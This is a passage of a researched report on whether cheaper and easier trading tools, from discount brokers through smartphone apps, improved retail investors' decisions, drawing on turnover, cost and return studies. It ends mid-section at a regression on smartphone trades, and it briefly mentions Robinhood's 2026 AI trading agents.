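# Did Trading Tools for Retail Investors Improve Their Decisions, and What Does That Predict for AI Agents?

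## Retail investors, their brokers and how their decisions are judged

Retail investors are individuals who invest their own money. They buy and sell shares, funds and options through a broker, a firm with access to the markets. Until 1975, stock exchange rules made all American brokers charge the same high fees. Since then, discount brokers, which carry out trades for low fees and give no personal advice, have competed to offer ordinary people new ways to trade: on a website, on a phone, without commission and, since 2026, through AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that can act for its user, for instance by placing trades.

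Brokers often present these tools as letting amateurs invest like professionals. Robinhood (2026), a US broker known for its phone app, announced its own agents under the headline "Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket". Finance researchers have studied since the 1990s whether brokers' customers made better decisions, often using the brokers' account records. The answer depends a good deal on how they measure decisions, because a trade costs more than the broker's fee and one good year is weak evidence of good judgement.

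### What happens to an order, and what it costs

When someone taps "buy" in an app, the order goes first to their broker, who chooses where to send it. *Trade Execution* (2013), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, lists the options: an exchange, an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at publicly quoted prices), or the broker's own inventory of shares. Most US retail brokers now use a few specialised market makers called wholesalers. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) counts four major ones. Wholesalers pay most brokers for these orders, a practice called payment for order flow.

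At any moment, buyers of a share pay one price, the ask, and sellers receive a lower one, the bid. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread, and an investor who buys and immediately sells loses the whole spread. Wholesalers often fill an order at slightly better than the quoted price, which brokers call price improvement. In the SEC's example, a customer who sells 500 shares at $20.05 when the quote is $20 receives $25 more. A quote covers only a set number of shares. A larger order uses those up and fills the rest at worse prices, moving the price against the investor who placed it. This price impact is slight for a few shares of a big company but can be considerable for a large order in a small one.

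Investors also pay a commission, which for a long time was the largest cost of trading. Zweig recalls in *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever* that before May 1975, a purchase of 100 shares at $25 carried a minimum commission of $49, or about 2% of the sum invested, before the spread. Small trades were still expensive two decades later. In *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean followed customers of a discount broker who moved from the telephone to the internet between 1992 and 1995. Including trades under $1,000, their average round trip (a purchase and a later sale) cost 5.1% in commissions and 1.2% in spread by phone, and 3.4% in commissions and 0.9% in spread online.

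Now that the large brokers charge no commission, most of the remaining cost of a trade comes from the price at which the order goes through. For *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed 85,000 market orders at the same moments through six accounts at five brokers. The average round trip cost between 0.07% and 0.46%, depending on the account, or $7 to $46 on a $10,000 position. Huang and colleagues extended the method to some 150,000 trades, but caution that most of their orders were only about $100 and that brokers may handle larger ones differently.

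The order screen may not show the customer this cost, and some people believe it does not exist. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) tested whether chatbots can correct financial misconceptions and recorded one false belief for each of 339 participants. Sixteen of them believed that trading without commission costs nothing, and the average strength of their belief was 59 on a scale from −100 to 100.

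### The tools, from 1975 to 2026

On 23 January 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule ending fixed commissions from 1 May, according to the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*. Charles Schwab and other new discount firms soon charged about $70 a trade, compared with the few hundred dollars customers were used to paying (Kelleher, 2019). Online brokers cut the price to around $14.95 in the 1990s and later to about $4.95.

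Smartphone apps followed in the 2010s. They gave customers access to their accounts all day, and some charged no commission. The large brokers dropped their own commissions within about a week in October 2019. Kiplinger's *Schwab, TD Ameritrade, E\*Trade, Fidelity Go Commission-Free* gives the dates as 3 October for TD Ameritrade, 7 October for Schwab and E\*Trade, and 10 October for Fidelity.

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026, and more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them by the end of September. On 29 September it announced agents inside its app that need no technical set-up. These will be open to millions of users, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). The earlier tools made it cheaper or easier for a person to carry out a decision. An agent can also make the decision if its owner turns off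 the setting that requires approval of each trade.

### Turnover, returns and return loss

Turnover is the share of a portfolio that an investor replaces in a period, usually a year. A common way to calculate it is

Turnover = ½ × (purchases + sales) ÷ average value of the portfolio

so that a turnover of 100% means replacing every holding once, on average. The gross return is the gain before trading costs and the net return the gain after them. Roughly,

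Net return ≈ gross return − turnover × cost of a round trip

A tool that lowers the cost of each trade may also raise the number of trades, which can cancel the saving. By Barber and Odean's averages, a round trip costs 6.3% by phone and 4.3% online. A customer who replaces half the portfolio each year therefore pays about 3.2% of its value by phone and 2.2% online. If turnover rises from 50% to 73% online, the customer pays about as much as by phone.

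Even a net return is hard to interpret alone, since a portfolio of risky shares will do well in most booms whoever chose it. Researchers therefore look at the abnormal return, the return above or below that of a benchmark with similar risk:

Abnormal return = investor's return − benchmark return

Barber and Odean used several benchmarks. One was the market as a whole. Another was the household's own portfolio as it stood at the start of the year, which gives the return the household would have had if it had left everything alone, and so isolates the effect of trading. They also used a regression that the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French devised:

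r − r<sub>f</sub> = α + β(r<sub>m</sub> − r<sub>f</sub>) + s·SMB + h·HML + ε

Here r is the portfolio's return, r<sub>f</sub> is the return on safe government bills and r<sub>m</sub> is the market's return. SMB is the extra return of small companies over large ones, and HML is the extra return of companies that are cheap relative to their book value over expensive ones. The abnormal return, α, is the average return that these factors don't explain.

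The choice of benchmark can change the conclusion about investors' decisions. Before they went online, the brokerage customers Barber and Odean studied had positive gross results on every measure except the comparison with their own starting portfolios, where the difference was practically zero. They had done well because of shares they already owned when the measurement began, and their trades had added almost nothing.

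Diversification needs its own yardstick, because a person with two lucky shares can show a fine return while taking a great deal of needless risk. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or Out*, studied Swedish households, whose assets the government recorded down to the single security in order to levy a wealth tax. They defined the return loss as the expected return a household gives up, at the level of risk it has chosen, by holding its own portfolio instead of a benchmark mixed with cash:

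Return loss = w × (S<sub>B</sub> × σ − μ)

Here w is the share of the household's portfolio in risky assets, σ is the volatility of those assets (the standard deviation of their yearly return), and μ is their expected return above that of cash. S<sub>B</sub> is the benchmark's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above that of cash divided by its volatility.

For a household in the middle of the Swedish range, the volatility σ of its risky holdings was 19.5%. The benchmark, a currency-hedged index of shares worldwide, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.452, so its expected return at the same volatility was 0.452 × 19.5%, or 8.8%, above cash. But about 55% of the variance in the household's risky holdings was unrelated to the world market, and the model assumes no reward for risk that investors could have diversified away. The household's expected return was therefore about 5.9% above cash, 2.9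 percentage points a year less than the benchmark's. Households also held a lot of cash, which reduced the median shortfall on the whole portfolio to 1.17% a year. For the worst-diversified 5% of households, the shortfall was 5% a year or more.

These are expected returns from a model, because past returns are too noisy to give a good estimate of a share's average return. A typical share in the data had a volatility of 55% and a little over eight years of history, which leaves an error of 19 percentage points around any estimate of its average return. An individual investor's results over a few years are also mostly noise, and a trader who has doubled an account may have decided badly.

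### Why the usual comparison is an index fund

An index fund holds a whole market, or a large part of it, at low cost. William Sharpe, the economist after whom the ratio is named, gave the best-known argument for measuring investors against one. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, calls an investor passive who always holds every security in the market in proportion to its value, and active if he or she does anything else. Every dollar in the market is then one or the other, and if p is the passive share,

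Market return = p × passive return + (1 − p) × active return

Before costs, passive investors earn the market return because they hold the market, so the average active dollar must earn it too. For example, if the market returns 8% and passive investors hold 40% of it, the active 60% must also average 8%. If the active share had averaged 9%, the whole market would have returned 8.6%. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average dollar earns less than the passive one. This argument doesn't assume that markets are efficient or that investors are rational. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, the recorded misconception for 52 of the 339 participants was that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns.

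Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that the market portfolio changes over time. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change their lists, so even passive investors must trade regularly. Active managers may gain enough from those trades to earn their fees. The objection is sound, so Sharpe's equality is only approximate. But the comparison needs a fund that customers could have bought instead, and any customer can still buy an index fund. Sharpe himself asked for a benchmark that is a real alternative and is chosen before the period begins.

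Sharpe's arithmetic concerns the average actively invested dollar, so it cannot show how retail investors in particular fare. Some active investors can beat the index as long as others fall behind it. Sharpe noted that professionals could come out ahead of passive investors even after costs, provided that individuals were foolish enough to make this possible by accepting inferior results. Account records are needed to find out whether individuals do get inferior results.

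The alternatives available to investors also differ by country. In Calvet and colleagues' Swedish data, the median return loss falls from 1.17% to 0.30%, or from $131 to $33 a year, when the benchmark is a world index without currency protection, which popular Swedish funds came close to offering. Against Swedish shares alone, the loss is slightly negative, so the median household did better than its home market.

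### What a better decision can mean

Most obviously, a decision is better if it brings a higher net return. It can also be better if it brings the same expected return with less risk, which return loss is designed to measure. Some researchers look instead for fewer known mistakes, such as putting most of one's savings into a few shares, trading on overconfidence or paying high fees for a fund that tracks the same index as a cheap one. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *AI Financial Advice*, where they compare a chatbot's recommendations with the economic theory of saving over a lifetime, which favours diversified share funds, a smaller share of stocks as people age, and a buffer of savings. A person who has kept everything in a bank account may also gain simply by investing in the market. In Sweden in 2002, 38% of households held no risky assets.

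These senses can conflict. Better-educated and richer Swedish households earned more for each unit of risk, but they also took more risk, and their average return loss was larger. Getting people into the market is worth less than it seems if they then invest poorly. Calvet and colleagues found that the households that stayed out resembled those that diversified badly. Allowing for this cut the estimated cost of staying out by almost half.

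In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave participants in an online investment experiment a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay in it. They could also get it to confirm beliefs that the researchers had planted in them, and those beliefs grew stronger. The chatbot helped if decisions are judged by participation, but the stronger planted beliefs count against it if they are judged by whether investors have sound reasons for a trade.

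### Separating the tool from its users

People who choose to use a tool are rarely typical, so their results may differ from other people's for reasons unrelated to the tool. This is called a selection effect. *Online Investors* (Barber and Odean, 2002) covers 1,607 customers who switched to online trading. They had been beating the market by more than 2% a year before the switch, and lagged it by more than 3% a year afterwards. Young men with high incomes who already traded actively and liked small, risky growth companies were the most likely to switch. Comparing online and phone customers on a single date would therefore have mixed the effect of the website with the effects of age, income and a taste for risk.

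Researchers have several ways around this. A within-person comparison looks at each investor's results before and after adopting the tool, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as sex or temperament. It cannot remove the effect of market changes over the same period, or of people switching after a lucky streak that would have ended anyway. Difference-in-differences accounts for the market by subtracting the change over the same period among similar people who did not adopt the tool. Barber and Odean matched investors who switched to online trading with households that had accounts of similar size, and the switchers' net performance still worsened by 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points a month more than that of the others. To account for luck, they also matched on returns in the year before the switch, and the main results hardly changed. Matching on past results cannot rule out that some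 customers may have gone online because they already planned to trade more. Randomised experiments can, because chance decides who gets the tool, as it did for the 374 participants in Damm and colleagues' study. But an online experiment cannot reproduce the experience of having one's own savings in an account for years, so evidence about a trading tool is most convincing when experiments and account records lead to the same conclusion.

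## Discount brokers: what cheaper trading did to turnover and returns

Discount brokers' account records are a good test of investors' own judgement, because these brokers give no advice. Full-service brokers who earn their living from commission may talk customers into needless trades, so heavy trading in those accounts may be due to the broker. In the late 1990s Odean, at first alone and then with Barber, used the records of one large American discount broker to find out whether customers' trades earned enough to cover their costs. If customers fell short mainly because of costs, cheaper trading ought to help them, but if they chose badly, it might only let them make bad trades more often.

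### Did customers buy better shares than they sold?

*Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (Odean, 1999) followed 10,000 accounts, chosen at random from those active in 1987, through the end of 1993. Customers who sold one share to buy another paid about 5% in commissions for the two trades and lost another 0.9% to the spread, so the new share had to beat the old one by nearly 6 percentage points for the switch to be worthwhile.

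On average, the new share did worse. In the year after each trade, the shares customers had bought returned 5.7%, and those they had sold returned 9.0%. So they gave up 3.3 percentage points before trading costs and about 9 points after them. Two years after the trades, the gap was still 3.3 points.

To test whether bad luck could explain the gap, Odean replaced each share with a random one of similar size and price relative to book value, kept the trade dates and recalculated the gap. Almost none of a thousand such runs produced a gap as bad as the real one. He also allowed for people selling because they needed cash, wanted to claim a tax loss or thought one holding had grown too large. When he kept only complete sales at a profit and purchases made within three weeks of a sale, and left out moves into larger and presumably safer companies, the gap widened to 5.8 percentage points over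 a year.

Someone who picked shares at random would lose only the trading costs, so these customers did worse than chance. Odean suspects that they misread freely available information, such as recent prices. They tended to buy shares that had risen over the previous two years, which then trailed the market over the next year.

His averages give a $1,000 trade the same weight as a $100,000 one. Weighted by value, commissions averaged only 0.9% on purchases and 0.8% on sales, far below the unweighted figures.

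### What active trading cost

A customer who picks badly when trading may still do well overall if most of the portfolio is left untouched. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined the whole portfolios of 66,465 households that held shares at the same broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household held shares worth $47,334 in about four companies and replaced 75% of them each year. A minority of very active traders raised that average, and the median household replaced about 31%.

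The average household earned 18.7% a year before costs, compared with 17.9% for the market, but 16.4% after costs. Vanguard's Index 500 fund, which was open to the same customers, returned 17.8%.

Barber and Odean then sorted the households into fifths by turnover. The yearly turnover below is twelve times their monthly figure.

| Households, by turnover | Yearly turnover | Gross return per month | Net return per month |
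|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2% | 1.48% | 1.47% |
| Second | 15% | 1.47% | 1.41% |
| Middle | 35% | 1.49% | 1.36% |
| Fourth | 72% | 1.51% | 1.27% |
| Highest fifth | 258% | 1.55% | 1.01% |

Gross returns hardly differ across the rows, while net returns fall steadily as turnover rises. Compounded over a year, the least active fifth earned 18.5% after costs and the most active fifth earned 11.4%, 6.5 percentage points less than the market. The most active households also held smaller and riskier companies, which did well in those years. After adjusting for this with the Fama-French regression, Barber and Odean found that these households' shares earned 0.36% a month less than expected even before costs, although the evidence for this shortfall is statistically weak.

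The differences in the table could reflect a selection effect, so comparing each household with its own starting portfolio is more convincing. The average household would have earned about two percentage points more a year by holding its January portfolio all year. Trading reduced the annual returns of the most active fifth by 6.8 percentage points more than those of the least active fifth.

The average household's shortfall is a fragile result. Shares that have risen lately tend to keep outperforming for some months, and these households leaned towards shares that had fallen. When Barber and Odean adjusted for this momentum effect, the shortfall shrank to 0.04% a month, too little to distinguish from zero. The gap between the most and least active fifths of households remained at 0.47% a month.

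Barber and Odean attribute the heavy trading to overconfidence. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, dispute that it is a sign of irrationality. Investors can have reasons to trade that returns don't measure, such as raising cash or changing how much risk they take. But those reasons don't easily explain a turnover of 258%, because an investor could move money in and out of an index fund at no charge. Taxes don't explain it either, because households turned over 68% of their shares a year even in retirement accounts, where selling at a loss brings no tax benefit.

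It is also unclear whether discount broking itself made customers worse investors. In 1978 Schlarbaum, Lewellen and Lease found "quite respectable" share-picking among 2,500 customers of a full-service broker. Barber and Odean suggest several reasons why their own results differ. The full-service customers may have received useful advice. The earlier study also relied partly on completed purchases and sales, which overstates the performance of people who sell their winners and keep their losers, and it did not adjust for a boom in small companies. Barber and Odean could not settle the question because they had no comparable records from a full-service broker.

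### Taiwan's complete record

Customers of one American broker may not be typical, but *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading lowered individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of the country's gross domestic product, while institutions gained 1.5 points a year. By Sharpe's arithmetic, professionals can come out ahead only if individuals get inferior results, as they did in Taiwan.

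Commissions and the tax on share sales each accounted for about a third of the individuals' losses. The rest came from poor choices of what to trade and when. Nearly all the losses on the trades themselves came from aggressive orders, in which the investor trades immediately by accepting a price someone else has already offered.

If Taiwanese investors had traded the same way but paid no commission or tax, their shortfall would have dropped from 3.8 points to a little over one. Cheaper trading can remove a large share of the loss if people do not respond by trading more or choosing worse investments.

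### The same turnover at today's costs

Barber and Odean put the average round trip in the 1990s at 4%, made up of 3% in commissions and 1% in spread, for trades above $1,000. A household that replaced 75% of its shares in a year lost

0.75 × 4% = 3 percentage points

or about $1,420 on the average portfolio of $47,334. This slightly overstates the loss, because a commission takes a smaller share of a larger trade. Weighted by value, a round trip cost about 2.4%, and the recorded gap between the average household's gross and net returns was 2.3 points.

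The broker experiment by Schwarz and colleagues provides a current trading cost for each account. The next table uses these costs to show how many percentage points of annual return an investor would lose at the turnover of the average household in the 1990s and at the turnover of the most active fifth.

| Cost of a round trip | Turnover of 75% | Turnover of 258% |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, discount broker, 1991–96 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
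| 0.44%, Interactive Brokers' commission-free account, 2021–22 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 0.31%, Robinhood, 2021–22 | 0.23 | 0.8 |
| 0.07%, TD Ameritrade, 2021–22 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

At Robinhood's trading costs, the average household would lose about $110 a year, down from $1,420. A Robinhood customer would have to replace the whole portfolio almost ten times a year to lose three percentage points of return.

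Trading costs differ by a factor of six among the brokers in this table, even though all of them advertise free trading. An ordinary small order should cost at most the quoted spread, and nothing if it trades at the midpoint. In the experiment, TD Ameritrade's customers recovered on average 47% of the spread and Robinhood's recovered 27%, where 50% would mean trading at the midpoint. The gap was just as wide when both brokers sent their orders to the same wholesaler, so wholesalers were giving different brokers different prices for the same trade at the same moment.

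Payment for order flow explains little of the difference in prices between brokers. Robinhood received about 0.2 cents a share from wholesalers, while its customers got prices 3.4 cents a share worse than TD Ameritrade's. Fidelity accepted no payment for order flow on shares, and its customers also got worse prices than TD Ameritrade's. Schwarz and colleagues found some evidence for another explanation. Wholesalers lose money on orders that all go in one direction, so they may offer worse prices to brokers whose customers tend to buy the same shares at the same time. Customers can hardly check any of this, because public execution reports do not break prices down by broker. The researchers compared brokers by trading with their own money, and lost about $23,000, according to Olin Business School.

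Brokers could also have recovered their lost commissions by accepting worse prices for customers. *How free is free?* (ECU College of Business, 2024) summarises work by Adams, Kasten and Kelley, who found only a minor rise in execution costs around the change of October 2019, far smaller than the commissions customers no longer paid. But ending commissions changed which products earn brokers money. Wholesalers pay more for options orders than for share orders, and the economists Ernst and Spatt argue that this gives brokers a reason to encourage customers to trade options.

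### Does removing the fee cure the problem?

In its 2019 annual report, Schwab's chief executive, Walt Bettinger, called investors "the ultimate winners" of the decision to end commissions. That would follow from the table if customers' behaviour stayed the same. If turnover rises and the quality of trades changes, the effect of removing a fee on the yearly net return is roughly

Gain ≈ T × f − ΔT × c + change in gross return

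where T is the old turnover, f is the fee per round trip, ΔT is the extra turnover and c is the cost of a round trip that remains.

eToro, an international online broker, provided a test in 2019 when it removed a fee of 0.8% in some countries, and only for share purchases without borrowed money. Even-Tov, So and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of more than 160,000 users and described the results in a letter to the SEC. They could make three comparisons at once, which CXO Advisory's *Effects of Zero Commissions on Retail Trading* (2022) lists: before and after the change, countries with and without it, and the trades it covered against leveraged and short trades, on which the fee remained. Comparing types of trade also guards against a local burst of enthusiasm for trading.

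Users' monthly trades and turnover both rose by over 30%. They also diversified more. Their gross performance did not change, but their net performance improved significantly. With turnover up 30%, the formula gives a gain of T × (f − 0.3 × c), so the extra trading cancels the saving only if the remaining cost, c, is more than three times the fee, f. If the 0.8% was the charge for a round trip and a further 0.46% in spread remained, a user with a turnover of 75% would gain about half a percentage point a year.

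This is good evidence that cheaper trading helped eToro's existing customers. But according to the investment writer Klement, who describes the same research, the most active users earned more than others before fees and had negative returns after them. Removing the fees also attracted new users, who were younger and less experienced and had smaller accounts. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how free trading affected them, because they had no earlier trades at eToro.

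Small accounts did badly when Taiwan made trading cheaper. In April 2017 the government halved the tax on day trades, in which an investor buys and sells the same share within a day, from 0.3% to 0.15%. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes a study by Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin of about 14,000 accounts that had day-traded in the previous year. Day-trading volume rose by 30%. If investors had traded as before, the tax cut should have added more than 1% to the average portfolio's return, but the return fell by 0.8%.

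Two terms in the formula worsened. The extra turnover came disproportionately from people who lost money on their trades, since the smallest accounts increased their day trading by 45% and the largest by 22%. Trades also got worse. Before the reform, day traders earned 0.28% before costs on each dollar traded, and costs used up all of it. The tax cut saved them 0.15%, but their net result improved by only 0.10%. They placed more orders at round prices and more often left old orders in place while the market moved. The least sophisticated investors' annual losses rose from about 6% of their portfolio to about 9%.

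Chen adds in a doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Financial Economics* (2026), that investors with large holdings gained from the reform, and that shares became easier to trade and less volatile within the day. The lower tax is still in force because legislators extended it to 2027 after the regulator warned that trading volume could otherwise fall by 30% (Liberty Times, 2025).

The two cases probably differ because of what became cheaper. eToro made it cheaper to buy and hold shares, and some users spread their money over more companies, which a fee had made expensive for someone with a few hundred dollars. Taiwan cut the cost only of positions that investors close the same day. Neither case supports a general rule that low costs ruin investors. But a fee can deter people whose trades lose money even before costs, and they have the most to lose when it is removed.

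### Retail buying as a predictor of returns

One study conflicts with Odean's result that the shares customers bought lagged those they sold. Kelley and Tetlock used data on $2.6 trillion of American retail trades from 2003 to 2007, about a third of all trading by people who manage their own accounts. Shares that retail investors bought more than they sold did better afterwards for at least one month and up to three, according to Columbia Business School.

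Barber, Lin and Odean explain how both can be true in *Resolving a Paradox* (2023). Tests of order imbalance usually give every share equal weight, but retail investors put much of their money into a few attention-grabbing shares that later do badly. Suppose retail investors put $1 million into each of nine companies, whose shares then gain 1%, and $91 million into a tenth, whose shares fall 2%. The ten shares gain 0.7% on average, so retail buying seems to predict good returns, even though the investors have lost 1.7% of their money.

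Barber, Lin and Odean tested a strategy that buys the shares with the heaviest net retail buying and bets against those with the heaviest net retail selling. It earned 6.6% a year among shares with little retail trading but lost 14.8% a year among shares with heavy retail trading. Klement, in *No, retail traders aren’t the smart money*, notes that retail buyers lost money on average within one to five days of a purchase, and that small trades did worse than large ones.

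Many recent findings about retail investors also rest on an imperfect way of identifying their trades. American market data do not show who placed an order, so researchers look for trades at prices that include a fraction of a cent, which wholesalers often give retail customers. In *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this method on the trades from the broker experiment. It identified 35% of them as retail, and misclassified purchases as sales or the reverse in 28% of those. Kelley and Tetlock used actual retail orders, so this problem doesn't affect their result, and the equal weighting matters more.

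### Did retail investors beat the index in 2025?

Veiga (2026), in *How ‘dumb money’ took over stock markets*, reports an analysis in which retail investors outperformed two index funds in 2025, SPY, which follows the S&P 500, and QQQ, which follows the Nasdaq 100. Veiga gives neither the margin nor the method. According to the research firm Vanda, retail investors traded $5.4 trillion in shares and exchange-traded funds that year, nearly 47% more than in 2024.

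The result is plausible. When the announcement of American tariffs in April 2025 sent the S&P 500 down by more than 10% in two days, retail investors bought over $5 billion of shares. People who bought after a fall did well in most recent years. Such a year is also consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic.

The claim would be stronger evidence of good decisions if it adjusted for risk. Suppose cash pays 4%, the market returns 18%, and retail investors hold shares that move 1.2 times as much as the market. Their expected return is 4% + 1.2 × 14%, or 20.8%. They would beat the index by 2.8 points without any skill, and lag it in a falling market for the same reason. Beating QQQ as well makes this explanation less likely, because the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 has wider price swings than the market. The size of the margin would still matter, as would the treatment of trading costs and of options,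 in which retail investors traded a further $650 billion.

An aggregate return also weights households by account size, so a few large accounts can outweigh many small ones. In Barber and Odean's data, the households' combined holdings earned 16.7% a year after costs, only 1.2 percentage points less than the market. But a quarter of the households beat the market by more than 6% a year, and another quarter trailed it by more than 8%.

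## Online and smartphone trading: what easier access did

Online trading saved discount brokers' customers money on each trade and spared them from phoning in orders. Smartphone apps later let them trade away from a desk. Easier access can lead investors to make trades they would not otherwise have made. It can also move trades they had already planned to a new channel, which leaves their portfolios as they would have been. A broker can't tell which has happened by counting orders on its new website, because the count rises in both cases.

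The best evidence comes from American brokerage customers who went online in the early 1990s, two company retirement plans that opened websites in 1998, and German bank customers who traded on both phones and computers in the 2010s.

### From telephone to website

Barber and Odean compared their 1,607 switchers with households that had accounts of similar size and kept trading by phone. Corrigan (1999), in *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*, gives figures from a draft of the study. The switchers already traded more, replacing 70% of their shares a year compared with 50% for the phone group. About 80% of the switchers rated their own experience as good or extensive, compared with 64% of the phone group.

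Among investors who switched to online trading, turnover jumped to an annual rate of 120% in the first month and later settled at 96%, well above its old level. Some of the first month's trades may have been ones that customers had put off until the cheaper account opened, but that backlog would soon have cleared and would not explain the lasting increase. Speculative trades, which are those not easily explained by a need for cash, taxes or rebalancing, doubled and made up about 60% of the increase.

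Customers varied widely around these averages. According to *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?*, the median household's turnover rose by only 1.4% after it switched to online trading, but a quarter of households raised theirs by 35% or more, and a tenth by 109% or more. So a minority of households accounted for most of the extra trading.

The draft gives these average returns compared with the market, in percentage points a year:

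| | Before going online | After going online |
|---|---|---|
| Gross return | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Net return | +2.4 | −3.5 |

Net performance fell by 5.9 percentage points a year. Trading costs rose from 1.8 points a year before the switch to 2.3 points after it, which explains only half a point of the fall. The rest came from worse returns on the switchers' shares before costs. Their choice of shares also seems to have worsened. Before the switch, the shares they bought beat those they sold by 0.29 points a month, a gap small enough to be chance. Afterwards, the shares they bought did worse than those they sold by 0.31 points a month.

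### Lower costs, faster execution and luck

Lower costs could explain the higher turnover without any mistake by investors. In the draft, the average cost of a round trip fell from 4.4% to 3.4% of the sum traded, so a trade expected to gain 4% became worth making. But investors who traded more for this reason should have earned better net returns, since they could have traded at the old rate and kept the saving. The same reasoning applies to faster execution and easier access. Someone with useful information should earn more from it if an order takes seconds, yet the switchers' gross returns fell.

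Barber and Odean therefore attribute the change to overconfidence. The switchers had reason to credit their good results to skill, and online trading may have added illusions of knowledge and control. Their investment style did not change significantly, so they had not moved into a different kind of share that then did badly.

Luck is harder to dismiss, since the switchers went online after a period of very good returns. Compared with the phone households, their net performance worsened by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points a year, depending on the benchmark, which is about half of the raw fall. The other half could reflect luck, market conditions or both.

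Luck probably does not explain the remaining half. Comparing each household with its own starting portfolio removes the advantage of the shares that had done so well for the switchers, and on this measure they fell behind the phone households by the full 3.1 points. The fall also remained after matching on past returns, though matching does not rule out that some customers went online because they meant to trade more. Corrigan adds that such early adopters may not resemble the people who followed them.

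### Retirement plans with and without a website

In a 401(k) plan, American employees pay part of their wages into a retirement account and choose among investments their employer offers. Choi, Laibson and Metrick (2001), in *How does the Internet affect trading?*, studied the plans of two large companies, code-named Alpha and Omega. Participants could move savings between funds only by phone until August 1998, when both plans opened a website. Alpha had over 10,000 participants and 11 investment options, and Omega had over 50,000 participants and 36 options.

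Participants paid nothing for a trade by either route, and orders went through at the day's closing price. The website therefore saved them time but not money, so the effect of easier access can be separated from that of lower fees, which was not possible with Barber and Odean's records. The employers also chose the launch date, and representatives said their main aims were better communication with staff and easier access to account information.

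Trading was rising in many places in the late 1990s. At Alpha the rate of trading quadrupled within 18 months of the website's opening, but a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the website with the effects of a volatile market. Choi and colleagues therefore used 17 large plans without a website as a control. In simplified form, they estimated

Trading = a + b × Web + c × (Web × days since opening) + d × trading at plans without a website + other controls

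where Web is 1 once the site is open and 0 before. The coefficient b captures an immediate jump and c captures growth over time. The other controls include recent returns, volatility and the day of the week.

Measured as the percentage of participants who trade on a given day, Alpha's estimates were −0.095 for b and 0.00072 for c. After 548 days, or about 18 months, the website's effect was

548 × 0.00072 − 0.095 = 0.30 percentage points

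Before the website, 0.269% of participants traded each day. The site raised trading frequency by about 112%, and Omega's site raised it by 81%. Neither plan had a significant jump in trading when its site opened. This is some evidence that the employers did not open their sites to meet a sudden demand for trading, though Choi and colleagues accept that the timing was not random.

Turnover grew less than trading frequency, by 45% at Alpha and 64% at Omega. Annualized over 252 trading days, it rose from about 84% to 122% at Alpha and from about 48% to 79% at Omega. The estimate for Alpha is only marginally significant. When Choi and colleagues counted only net movements between asset classes, so that one worker's move from shares to bonds cancelled another's opposite move, they found no significant increase at either company.

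Turnover lagged because people made smaller trades on the website. The average sale at Alpha was $59,344 online and $99,924 by phone, and at Omega it was $32,552 online and $64,422 by phone. Web users had smaller accounts, but they also sold a smaller share of them at a time, 55% per sale at Alpha compared with 71% by phone. Before the site opened, future web users had moved about the same share of their accounts per trade as those who stayed with the phone, so the website seems to have changed the size of their trades. Choi and colleagues compare it to a new supermarket opening a mile from home when the old one was 20 miles away, which leads people to shop more often and buy less on each trip.

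Part of the extra activity was the same money split into smaller trades, and part was new trading. Choi and colleagues measured this effect over the first 18 months and warn against projecting it forward, since growth could slow once everyone who wanted to use the site had found it.

To see whether the trades made money, they tested whether each day's net flow into shares, through the website and by phone, predicted the return on the S&P 500. They found no evidence that web users timed the market well. At one company, higher flows into shares through the website tended to come before lower returns, but web users did not do significantly worse than phone users. A pointless trade also cost these workers much less than it cost Barber and Odean's customers, because they paid no commission and no tax on their gains.

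In an earlier draft, Choi and colleagues tested some of the habits that commentators blamed on the internet. Web users were no more likely than phone users to trade in the same direction as one another, and phone users more often reversed a trade within five days. Web users chased recent market gains more, but this seemed to reflect who had chosen the website. Like the discount broker's online customers, they tended to be younger and better paid, and at Alpha, where the records included sex, they were more often men. But Alpha's most frequent phone traders were less likely to try the site, while the broker's active traders were the first to go online.

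### The same investor on two devices

A more direct test compares trades that the same person made through different channels in the same month. *Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) does this with records from two large German banks, which identify the device used for every order. The banks launched their trading apps in 2010 and 2013. Of about 150,000 customers, more than 18,000 used an app at least once, and these customers made about 15% of their trades on it. Even before their first app trade, they traded ten times a month, compared with five for other customers, and bought more volatile assets. They were also about eight years younger and more often male.

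To keep these differences out of the results, Kalda and colleagues compared purchases that one person made in one month on different devices:

y = β × Smartphone + δ + ε

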